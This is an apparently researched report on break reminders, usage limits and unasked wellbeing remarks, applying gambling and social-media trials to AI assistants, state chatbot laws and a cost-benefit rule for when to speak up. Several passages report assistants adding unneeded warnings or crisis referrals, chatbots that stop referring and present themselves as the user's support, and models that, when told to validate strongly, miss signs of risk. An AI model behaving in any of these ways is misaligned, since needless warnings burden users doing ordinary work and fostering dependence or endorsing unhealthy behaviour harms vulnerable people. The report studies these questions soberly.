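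People stopped using the app within a minute of about a third of the reminders. This is hard to compare with the 1% of slot players who stopped at a pop-up, because the Wellspent group received 19,522 reminders in one week, or about 80 a day each. Users could set the reminders to return every few minutes, and some complained of a bug that repeated ones they had already dismissed. Someone who ignores four reminders and stops at the fifth has still stopped scrolling, so the share of reminders people obeyed is a poor measure of how well the reminders work, and the time people spent on the app is a better one.

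### Chosen and imposed limits

The difference between TikTok's 1.5 minutes and the 22 and 29 minutes from self-set limits is weak evidence that people resist what others impose on them, for reasons shown in the table.

| Tool | Who decided on it | When it interrupts | People | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok's prompt | The company | After 60 minutes in a day | Teenage users | 1.5 minutes a day less |
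| Danish pauses | Researchers | On opening an app | 269 teenagers | Significantly less use |
| one sec | The user | On opening an app | 280 users | 36% of openings abandoned |
| Wellspent | The user | After a self-set stretch of use | 70 adults | 29 minutes a day less on one app |
| Phone Dashboard | The user, after a guided offer | At a self-set daily limit | 1,933 adults | 22 minutes a day less on six apps |

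TikTok's prompt differs from the self-set limits in who chose it, how old the users were, how easy it was to get past and how often it appeared. Any of these could explain the difference in results. The Danish trial suggests that choice may not be the whole explanation, because the researchers decided which teenagers got the pauses, and the pauses still worked. However, those teenagers had joined a study, which most TikTok users have not.

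People who install a limiting app already want to change, and might have cut down without it. A randomised trial accounts for this because the comparison group signed up too, but it can't show how the tool would affect people who never wanted it. In the Phone Dashboard experiment, the benefits on the survey measures (mainly of compulsive use and wellbeing) were two to three times as large among people who started out more interested in restricting their use. Forcing the limits on everyone would probably have produced a smaller average benefit and much more annoyance.

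But whether people want a limit can change. Before the experiment, only 23% of participants said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, and 34% were not interested at all. Most set one anyway when a survey took them through the steps. In *Digital addiction*, a policy paper based on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suspect that merely making the feature available would have had less effect. The British bank trial supports this suspicion, since customers there had to contact the bank to set a limit and hardly any did.

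This suggests raising the subject of limits unasked and letting people choose their own on the spot, as a middle course between imposing a limit and waiting for people to look for one. The Norwegian callers did much the same when they offered to lower a customer's loss limit during the call.

The policy paper goes further by proposing that governments could require default limits that users can adjust or turn off. TikTok's 60-minute limit is roughly of this kind, and its result is not encouraging. The paper also suggests that self-set limits may not suit teenagers, who may not yet have a settled view of how much social media is good for them. The age group that governments worry about most may therefore be the least likely to choose a limit. The evidence on imposing one ranges from the Danish pauses to TikTok's prompt.

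### Before use or after long use

A pause when an app opens interrupts people before they are absorbed in it. But it appears every time, even when they only want to answer a message, and some users of the one sec app found that a nuisance. A prompt after long use doesn't interrupt short visits, but it comes when stopping is harder. None of the trials in the table tested both timings on similar people, so they can't show which is better.

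Even within one approach, designers have little evidence to guide them. *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026) describes an experiment in which the viewer's own face, their name or plain black fills the screen for five seconds after every 20th short video. Its designers found no established research on how often to interrupt or for how long, so they chose both by testing the system on five people. Because the control group is also interrupted, with the black screen, the experiment compares the content of the interruptions and can't measure the effect of interrupting.

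How long a delay should last depends on how quickly temptation fades. Allcott and colleagues argue that a short wait is enough if temptation fades within minutes, because people deciding whether they want more Instagram in two minutes' time will make a choice closer to the one they would have made in advance. They can still continue after the wait if they have a good reason. People may abandon a tool if they can't extend its limits, but a limit they can lift instantly, like most limits built into phones, may not restrain them much.

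Students in the blackjack trial had stronger cravings after the longer break, which is a reason to doubt that temptation always fades so fast. But they had to stay at a desk, while someone locked out of Instagram can do something else. Allcott and colleagues are now comparing the delays they randomly assigned, which should show how long a delay must be for people to stop asking for more time.

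## What AI assistants do now, and what is known about its effects

ChatGPT and Claude both have break reminders, which suggest a pause after long use. OpenAI shows ChatGPT's reminder to people who haven't asked for one, much as TikTok does with its one-hour prompt. Anthropic lets Claude's users schedule their own, as the Wellspent app does.

### ChatGPT's reminder and the debate before it

ChatGPT's break reminder first appeared on 4 August 2025. In the example in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a pop-up headed "Just checking in" reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Users have to click or tap the box before they can continue, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT will now remind you to take breaks, following mental health concerns*.

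This is a self-appraisal message, since it leaves the judgement to the user. It doesn't show the time spent, and neither button clearly ends the chat, whereas the Danish reality check had one marked "Log out". Someone who clicks "This was helpful" may be leaving or may only be closing the box, so clicks alone would be a poor measure of how many people stop. In the announcement, OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last to trigger the reminder, only that it would keep adjusting when and how reminders appear.

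Hill and Valentino-DeVries, in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, trace the idea for the feature to research that OpenAI's safety staff began with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in autumn 2024. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

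The safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but were unsure how hard to press the product team. Three employees told the reporters that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The company did not adopt the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

Heavy use may make people lonelier, but lonely people may also use ChatGPT more, so the sceptics had a point. The study was a good reason to test a break reminder, but it was not evidence that one would work. A company with hundreds of millions of users could have run that test at little expense by showing the reminder to a random half of those in long sessions, and it could have detected even a very small effect.

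### Claude's dashboard and self-set reminders

Anthropic released a beta version of a dashboard called Reflect on 9 July 2026. It summarises a person's chats over the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, including the main topics and the times of heaviest use (Anthropic, *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, 2026). It also occasionally shows a question, such as which task users would like to keep doing themselves even if Claude were quicker at it, and they can discuss their answer with Claude.

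Users can also set two kinds of reminder, neither of which locks them out of Claude (Anthropic, *Set break reminders and quiet hours*). A break reminder appears after the user has spent a chosen amount of time with Claude in a day, and they can stop, snooze the reminder or dismiss it. Quiet hours trigger a reminder when someone opens Claude during a period they had set aside for something else.

Users set these reminders themselves, so the reminders are not unasked interventions in the usual sense, and they help only people who look for them. As with voluntary gambling limits, few people may do so unless prompted. Claude also creates the summary only when the user opens the page. However, Anthropic adds unasked support resources to some summaries that touch on distress, and keeps such topics out of the opening lines and the percentages.

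In Engadget's *Claude's new Reflect dashboard wants to help you log off of Claude*, Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of wellbeing policy, said the aim was to help people meet their goals more efficiently "and hopefully get off of Claude". At launch, the dashboard did not show how long people had spent with Claude. Linthicum said the company had not been tracking that figure, partly because the product team didn't want to maximise it. The reason is respectable, but without the figure, Anthropic could not have known whether a reminder led people to spend less time with Claude.

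Critics quoted in The Next Web's *Claude can now tell you that you use Claude too much* suspect that a tool listing everything Claude does for someone may also keep them hooked. The dashboard does recommend new ways to use Claude. Engadget's reporter followed its suggestion to set up a fact-checking template and found it useful. Reflect could therefore increase use in some people and reduce it in others, and nobody has published the net effect.

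### What California and New York require

Two American states require companion chatbots to give notices. In California, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. It may well cover a general assistant that people also talk to about their lives.

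| Law | Who gets the notice or limit | What the company must do | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Section 1702 | All users | State that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start and at least every three hours | Since 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human | Since 1 January 2026 |
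| California, SB 1119 | Users under 18 | Limit use by default to one hour a session and two hours a day, with usage reminders and periodic notices that the chatbot is AI | From 1 July 2027 |

The New York wording comes from the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) and its starting date from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Neither state requires a break reminder for adults, so OpenAI's pop-up is more than these laws require. California entitles adults only to a notice that the chatbot is artificial, and only if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human.

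SB 243 took effect at the start of 2026, according to Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots*. In September 2026, the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes SB 243's three-hour break reminder for minors but sets no date for the deletion. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, while SB 1119's new limits start on 1 July 2027. For the six months in between, no California law seems likely to require a break reminder for anyone.

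The new limits are much stricter than the old reminder. Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change them. Companies that don't determine a user's age must apply the protections to everyone. Chatbots also must not discourage a child from taking breaks or suggest that the child needs to return often.

Gaps in the law could weaken its limits. It does not define a "single continuous usage session" or state how long a child must stay away before starting another. A similar gap led to the dispute in Norway over "an hour's play". The two-hour daily total applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot. Uncertainty about similar workarounds made China's limits on gaming hard to evaluate.

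SB 1119 also covers emergencies. When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, it must either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. CalMatters' *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

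The laws will produce some data, though not much about whether people benefit. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These counts will show how often a message appeared, but not whether anyone called. Audits under SB 1119, due from 2029, must describe how companies tested whether their protections work. The audits could include the first real measurements of break reminders and time limits for chatbots, but the public will see only a high-level summary.

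### No published trial of a break reminder

A search of preprints found no trial of whether a break reminder in an AI assistant changes how long people use it or how they feel. The OpenAI and Anthropic announcements report no results either. The best available evidence is from similar prompts elsewhere, which had little effect. Nearly all slot players clicked past the pop-up that appeared after 1,000 games, and TikTok's prompt barely reduced teenagers' use. But people may find it easier to leave a chatbot than a slot machine, especially if they came to get something done.

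The closest experiment tested obstacles within a conversation instead of breaks from it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people completed short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six deliberately awkward ones. One rejected prompts of fewer than 20 words. Another showed its reply for only 15 seconds at a time.

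All six obstacles made the tasks slower and more laborious, but also made people feel that the writing was more their own. The same obstacle could help one person and hinder another, depending on what they were trying to do. Chen and Gero were not trying to reduce chatbot use and did not measure wellbeing, so the experiment can't show whether a break reminder would help. They considered making people wait a long time for each reply, but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. A forced break in the middle of a task might seem disproportionate or punitive too.

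### Two weeks without AI assistants

The evidence is much better on what happens when people stop using AI altogether. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to give up AI assistants. Between May and July 2026, they randomly assigned 306 to abstain for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

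About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, so these were not mainly people with AI companions. The table shows how much more the 14-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.02 |
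| Social interactions a day (daily surveys) | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising (daily surveys) | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working (daily surveys) | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The fall in loneliness is small, at 0.10 standard deviations, which would take someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. Emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. According to the abstract, abstaining significantly increased the time people spent socialising, but the average difference between the groups was not significant. The gap between them did grow significantly over the two weeks.

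The loneliness result is also tentative. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Zhao and colleagues had specified separate predictions for loneliness and emotional state, but did not adjust for testing both. Doubling the p-value to allow for this raises it from 0.028 to 0.056. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. The researchers adjusted statistically for the missing answers, and a second analysis gave estimates of similar size, but no method can fully correct for people dropping out for unknown reasons.

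On the other hand, the difference in loneliness had not faded two weeks after the abstention ended, measuring 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. The 14-day group also reported using AI less than the one-day group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, actual use did not differ significantly between the groups. The 14-day group may have got back into the habit of asking friends and colleagues, or may have been inclined to describe themselves as changed after giving up AI for two weeks.

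Even if the benefit is entirely real, it doesn't show that break reminders help. A reminder works only if it persuades someone to stop, whereas this experiment blocked the websites and paid people $80 for complying. Even so, 19% of the 14-day group who finished the study broke the rules at least once.

Everyone in the comparison group also gave up AI for a day, so the experiment estimates the effect of 14 days compared with one. It can't show whether a one-day break helps, let alone a ten-minute one. The difference in socialising widened over time, so the benefit may take time to develop.

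A short pause is also unlikely to cause the same changes, because users can click "Keep chatting" or return to ChatGPT soon afterwards. Some participants asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues because they couldn't ask ChatGPT. About 8% of the 14-day group's written answers explicitly mentioned turning to people in this way, and 19% described seeking more contact in general.

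The experiment also casts some doubt on triggering reminders by time. People who had had a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from abstaining, but people who used AI for more hours a day did not benefit more than lighter users. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years, which a reminder after a long session would do little to change. They consider complete abstention an impractical remedy and would prefer assistants that actively support contact between people.

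### Replies to people in distress

AI companies also try to change how their models reply when someone seems to be in trouble. In the August 2025 announcement, OpenAI admitted that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It said it was developing tools to detect distress and that more than 90 physicians had helped build scoring guides for long conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab later found a newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

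These tests score what a model writes. Good scores matter because a reply that encourages a delusion can do obvious harm, but they don't show what a real person would do after reading a better reply.

The same is true of the most detailed study of referrals so far, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

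In every conversation, the chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped doing so after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued to do so through an average of 9.94 out of ten refusals. In all five comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

The chatbots should not be ranked by persistence, because they followed up in different ways. The Claude models rarely repeated the referral, but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The measure also stops at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that made another referral two messages later would count as having dropped it. Nepal and colleagues partly addressed this by recording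 new referrals after the change of subject, which occurred in 54% of conversations. These were far more likely when the user had expressed an intention to act.

Other results are more clearly worrying. Chatbots that stopped referring people sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Volunteers in suicide prevention learn to do nearly the opposite. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user. The Norwegian callers asked heavy gamblers about their own reasons instead of arguing with them. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot that asked such questions would get more people to call a crisis line.

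The study used a scripted user instead of real people, and the script gave the same refusals whatever the chatbot wrote. The researchers also accessed the models directly, without the extra instructions and safety systems that consumer apps may add.

The evidence on what people do after a referral comes from elsewhere. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people call when a search engine displays a crisis line, and that programmes to encourage help-seeking have improved attitudes towards it but have not, on average, changed behaviour. Giving the right phone number in the first reply is a sensible minimum, but many people will not act on it.

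### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

The argument for New York's three-hour notice is that reminding people they are talking to an AI interrupts a growing attachment before feelings develop. BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) quotes a lawmaker named Bores, who argued that people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as a human anyway.

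UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that required reminders that users are talking to a chatbot are unlikely to do much for people who knowingly chose one, and could add to the distress of people who are already isolated. The risk probably depends on the conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. The reminder may be painful for someone who turned to a chatbot out of loneliness, but may not bother someone chatting about less emotional matters.

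This argument does not come from an experiment. The claim that reminders do little has some indirect support, since warnings that corrected false beliefs about roulette did not reduce gambling, and most users of companion chatbots presumably have no false belief to correct. The claim that reminders hurt lonely people is plausible but untested. According to Michigan State University (2026), the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to phrase them.

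In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. People with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and people who did so reported lower wellbeing, which gives some idea of who would see these notices. Because the survey was taken at one time, it can't show whether chatbot companionship lowers wellbeing or unhappy people seek it out. Interrupting it may help in the first case, but in the second the notices would reach the people they are most likely to hurt.

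Vulnerable users would also be hard to identify and spare by asking people why they use a chatbot. In this survey, only 12% chose companionship as their main reason, but 51% described their chatbot with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Hours of use would not identify vulnerable users well either, because more intense use generally went with higher wellbeing in the survey, unlike in the research by OpenAI and MIT.

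New York's law allows up to three hours between notices, so a company could reduce the risk by showing one earlier, at a calm point in the conversation, instead of waiting for the three-hour limit, which might fall at a painful point.

### Annoyance at unneeded responses

AI assistants may offer help to users who don't need it. For example, an assistant might remind a programmer to take a break during a long but ordinary working day, or give a crisis line number in reply to a novelist's question about a character. A search found no study that measured how often such responses annoy people who don't need them, or whether those people ignore later ones.

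Studies of related products give some indication of how users might react. Chen and Gero note that annoyance and frustration recur in earlier studies of apps that slow people down or interrupt them. The French gambling trial also found irritation, along with approval.

*FocusBuddy* (2026) reports a small study of a virtual pet, attached to a water bottle, that prompts desk workers to drink and take breaks. The main problem was timing. Of the 20 participants, 8 complained of prompts that arrived while they were concentrating, for instance during a presentation. One person ignored two prompts while working on a difficult problem, then got up at the third, which came just after they had solved it. Another disliked the "skip" option because it made the pet look sad, so a ten-minute delay felt like a penalty. Participants asked for a snooze button that wouldn't make them feel guilty, which Claude's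 break reminder has. An AI assistant could probably time prompts better than a water bottle, because the conversation often shows when a task is finished.

Complaints about AI assistants themselves are mostly anecdotes. Codependent AI's *the truth about long conversation reminders*, a blog post for people with AI companions, objects to hidden instructions that it says Anthropic attaches to users' messages when a conversation gets long or a classifier flags something. Users see only a change in Claude's replies. The post is evidence that some people resent this, but not of how many do or whether the instructions protect anyone.

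Clinicians are also concerned that safety training can make chatbots less clinically helpful by leading them to insert crisis resources where they don't belong. Nepal and colleagues cite recent work that makes this argument. This concern may be why newer chatbots repeat referrals less, though Nepal and colleagues' study could not determine the reason for the change.

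## Deciding when an assistant should raise wellbeing unasked

An assistant that often mentions wellbeing will annoy many users who are fine, but never mentioning it will fail some who are in trouble. A company can handle this in four ways: let the assistant raise wellbeing only with users who have opted in, let it do so when a conversation contains clear signs of trouble, prompt everyone at fixed intervals, or change the product instead of advising the user.

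### Four policies

Waiting for users to opt in intrudes on them least. People who ask for a reminder have chosen the goal themselves, so the reminder hardly threatens their freedom, and the company needn't search anyone's chats for signs of distress. But few people opt in to anything of this kind, as the figures on voluntary gambling limits show. A direct offer helps, since most participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment set a limit once a survey took them through the steps. An assistant could ask each new user once whether they want it to mention long sessions or late nights. Users won't have requested that question either, but it takes a few seconds and need not come up again.

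Raising wellbeing only when a user shows clear signs of trouble is closer to what a friend would do. Someone who writes that they have borrowed money to keep betting has already raised the subject, and it would be strange for the assistant to ignore it. But this policy misses users who don't mention their troubles, and it relies on the model to tell a real sign from a joke, a plot for a novel or a question about somebody else.

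Prompts at fixed intervals don't require judgements about individual users, and they single nobody out. They reach people who would never mention a problem, and a regulator can easily check whether a company shows them. But almost nobody who sees one needs it, and most slot players and TikTok users seem to have ignored them.

Changing the product doesn't require persuading people. A company could train its model not to end every reply with an invitation to continue, or make it easy to stop a task halfway and pick it up the next day. It could also lock people out for a while, as Norsk Tipping does, though many users would find that far more intrusive than a remark.

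The tone of replies is also part of the product. In *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, Lalwani and Salam (2026) gave six language models 80 invented messages from people describing unhealthy behaviour and asking for approval or help with it. Each model answered every message three times, once with no extra instructions, once with an instruction to be supportive and friendly, and once with an instruction to "strongly validate the user's feelings". Another model, GPT-4o, scored the 1,440 replies from 0 to 2 on several qualities.

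| Quality of the reply | No instruction | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

Ordinary friendliness did not significantly reduce safety, but strong validation made most of the models worse at noticing trouble. Claude and MiniMax stayed safe under all three instructions. A developer who wants an assistant to speak up at the right time should therefore first check that its instructions don't discourage this. The experiment can't show how often the models would worry people needlessly. All 80 messages described clearly unhealthy behaviour, and the scoring didn't penalise unnecessary concern, so a model that warned everyone could have scored well.

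### The Reno model and the public health model

Gambling researchers have debated a similar question for two decades. Bjørseth and colleagues describe two frameworks that have shaped efforts to prevent gambling harm. One, the Reno model, is based on informed choice. Under this model, gamblers should have as much information as possible, but "the ultimate decision to gamble or not lies with the gambler". Protective measures should intrude as little as possible on people who gamble for fun, and prevention should focus on at-risk groups.

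Supporters of the public health model see gambling harm as a population-wide problem with social and economic causes that researchers can identify. They favor information campaigns like those on tobacco and alcohol, but also rules that restrict everyone, such as mandatory loss limits and breaks, and shorter opening hours. They argue that the Reno model reflects libertarian ideology and has done little to protect people while gambling grew rapidly.

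The opt-in policy fits the Reno model best, and compulsory changes to the product fit the public health model. Speaking up when users show clear signs of risk also fits the Reno model, because it targets those users and leaves others alone. Fixed prompts combine the two models, since they leave the decision to the user but interrupt everyone.

The main disagreement is over whether a company should have to justify acting or not acting when nobody knows how much good a measure does. Under the Reno model, it needs a good reason to interrupt people who are enjoying themselves, while under the public health model it needs a good reason to leave a known hazard in place. For AI assistants, the answer can differ from one feature to another. A closing line meant only to keep someone chatting benefits no user, so users lose nothing if it is removed for everyone. A two-hour lock-out would take something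 valuable from students, programmers and disabled people who rely on an assistant, and imposing it on adults would require much better evidence than exists now.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Both companies publish long descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, but a model may not behave that way.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Anthropic's Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as the immediate request. In their example, a user says that their boss will fire them unless they fix some code. Claude "might notice this stress and consider whether to address it", but they don't say whether it should address it.

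Their standard for reliance is whether the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and that is fine. The case is different if they have said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on Claude isn't in their interest. When someone turns to Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about them having other support.

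Askell and Carlsmith are just as wary of interference. They regard paternalism and moralising as disrespectful, and the faults they list include unrequested lectures, unnecessary warnings and condescension about people's ability to make their own decisions. They suggest imagining two reporters, one writing about harm done by AI assistants and the other about preachy assistants, and avoiding replies that either could use in a story. This is a sensible way to keep both kinds of error in mind, but it doesn't show how to weigh one against the other.

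OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) emphasised freedom, with the aim to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible.

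*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary, quotes the new text at length. The passage closest to unasked advice gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point out what the user may have overlooked and help them reflect. But it must not treat its own prediction of what they would eventually choose as "a decision the user has already made", because a model that privately decides what people really want risks paternalism. OpenAI had already taken this position in August 2025, when it described its role in personal problems as "guiding—not deciding".

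In practice, the two companies' positions are close. Both permit an unasked remark, both leave the decision with the user, and neither passage explains how strong the signs of trouble must be before the model comments. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the Spec's new examples, several principles support the same answer, so the examples are little help with difficult cases. That criticism applies here, since the difficult cases are those where care for someone's wellbeing conflicts with respect for their choices.

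### A decision rule

The trade-off is easier to examine as a formula. Suppose an assistant is considering one unasked remark about a user's wellbeing. It should speak when

p(eB − r) > (1 − p)c

where

- p is the chance that the user is heading for harm
- e is the chance that speaking helps a person who is
- B is the benefit if it does help
- r is the cost of resistance in someone at risk, such as irritation or a conversation cut short
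- c is the cost of a false alarm.

The left side is the chance that this user is at risk, multiplied by the expected gain from speaking to someone who is. The right side is the expected harm from bothering someone who is fine. Solving for p shows that the assistant should speak when p is above the threshold c / (eB − r + c).

The numbers in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities for an AI assistant. B is 100 throughout, so preventing the harm is worth as much as avoiding 100 ordinary false alarms, each counted as 1.

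| Kind of remark | e | r | c | Speak if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately effective | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| Weakly effective | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Very weakly effective | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Weakly effective, but hardly intrusive | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2% |
| Weakly effective and accusing | 0.05 | 1 | 5 | 56% |

The threshold depends heavily on e, the chance that speaking helps. If speaking helps one person in five, the assistant should speak when the chance of harm exceeds 5%. If it helps one in 20, the chance of harm must exceed 20%. If it helps one in 100, no level of risk justifies the remark, because even when harm is certain, the expected benefit (0.01 × 100 = 1) only offsets the resistance the remark provokes. The pop-up after 1,000 slot games ended about one in 100 of the sessions it interrupted. Ending a session isn't the same as preventing harm, so that figure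 can't be used directly as e, but it suggests that an e of 0.2 is optimistic for a passing comment.

Making a remark less intrusive can help as much as making it more effective. A short question inside an otherwise useful reply might bother people a tenth as much as a box that blocks the screen. With e at 0.05, that lowers the threshold from 20% to 2%. An accusing remark raises the threshold because it hurts people who have done nothing unwise.

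r should include the risk that a remark backfires. If a remark had a 1% chance of causing the full harm in someone who would otherwise have avoided it, r would rise by 1. With e at 0.05 and the other costs at 1, the threshold would rise from 20% to 25%. None of the gambling trials comes close to ruling out a backfire effect that small.

The rule compares only speaking now with never speaking, although waiting ten minutes may be better than either. It also leaves out what the assistant learns from the user's answer. A question such as "Is this a deadline, or has it been like this for a while?" can help with the next decision even if it changes nothing by itself.

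### Why most alarms would be false

Estimating p is hard because few sessions involve serious trouble. Suppose that 1 in 500 sessions is harmful, and that a detector catches 90% of the harmful sessions (its sensitivity) and ignores 95% of the harmless ones (its specificity). These numbers are illustrative too, and most people would consider the detector's rates good.

Among 100,000 sessions, 200 are harmful, and the detector flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,800 harmless sessions, which is 4,990. Only 180 of its 5,170 flags are correct (about 3.5%), so it flags about 28 harmless sessions for each harmful one.

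The chance of harm is therefore 3.5% after an alarm, up from 0.2% before it, which is below both the 5% and 20% thresholds. An assistant that made an ordinary remark after every alarm would do more harm than good, even if the remark helped one in five of the people at risk.

Better detection would fix this, but with sensitivity still at 90%, specificity would have to reach 96.6% for the detector's alarms to meet the 5% threshold and 99.3% for them to meet the 20% threshold. Looking only where harm is more common would also help. In a group where 1 in 50 sessions is harmful, 27% of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

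A further sign would raise the estimated chance of harm from 3.5% to 39% if it were as informative as the alarm and independent of it. Signs of trouble are seldom independent, though. A late hour, a long session and badly typed messages often occur together, and a deadline alone may explain all three.

Prompting everyone at fixed intervals means using no detector. If the chance of harm is 0.2% and the prompt helps one in 20 of the people at risk, it passes the test only if c, which measures how bad a false alarm is, is below about 0.01, a hundredth of the value assumed for an ordinary remark. People in very long sessions may be at higher risk than average, which would make the requirement less strict. Even then, only a prompt that people barely notice would pass, and such a prompt is unlikely to help one in 20 of the people at risk.

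### How far the gambling evidence carries over

An assistant has a clear advantage over a slot machine because it can read what the user writes. A gambling company's software can record an hour of play, but not whether the player could afford the money they spent. A user may tell an assistant that they work nights or have an exam tomorrow, or may describe a panic attack. The assistant can also ask a question and adapt to the answer, as the Norwegian callers did, although their success may not carry over to text.

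Length of use, however, is much weaker evidence of harm with an assistant than in gambling, where it is already poor evidence. Each extra hour on a slot machine has a predictable cost, since the house keeps a share of every stake, but six hours with an assistant might produce a thesis chapter or a working program.

Harm is also harder to define for AI assistants than for gambling, where researchers can at least count money and use an established questionnaire. It is reasonable to call reliance healthy if the person would endorse it on reflection, but logs don't record that. Two widowers might each talk to a chatbot for three hours every evening, one in addition to seeing friends and the other instead of seeing them. Somebody also has to decide how large B is, and if the company does, it can justify almost any amount of interference by assuming that the harm is grave enough. It could then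 act paternalistically based on a number that users never see. Relying on goals that users have stated would be safer, at least when the danger is not extreme.

Monitoring for distress also intrudes on users' privacy. A gambling company must record every bet to settle accounts, whereas looking for distress means analysing conversations for a purpose the user may not expect. The decision rule omits this intrusion because it affects everyone, whether or not the assistant speaks. If the detector's specificity were 99% and a remark helped one in five people at risk, speaking at every alarm would produce a net benefit of about 0.024 units per session. That benefit would disappear if users minded the monitoring even a fortieth as much as they mind one false alarm.

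Memory makes the privacy problem worse. Newsroom America reports that the revised Model Spec has a new part on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as using such context silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information. Silent use suits a preference for short answers better than it suits concern about wellbeing, because a user who gets more cautious replies after an old remark can't know why or correct a mistake. An assistant that acts on an old remark about drinking, for example, should mention the remark, and if mentioning it would feel creepy, the assistant probably shouldn't act on it.

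The companies' incentives also differ. A casino profits directly from long play. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked, but it also pays attention to whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes they will subscribe. OpenAI therefore has some interest in heavy use, though less than a casino does.

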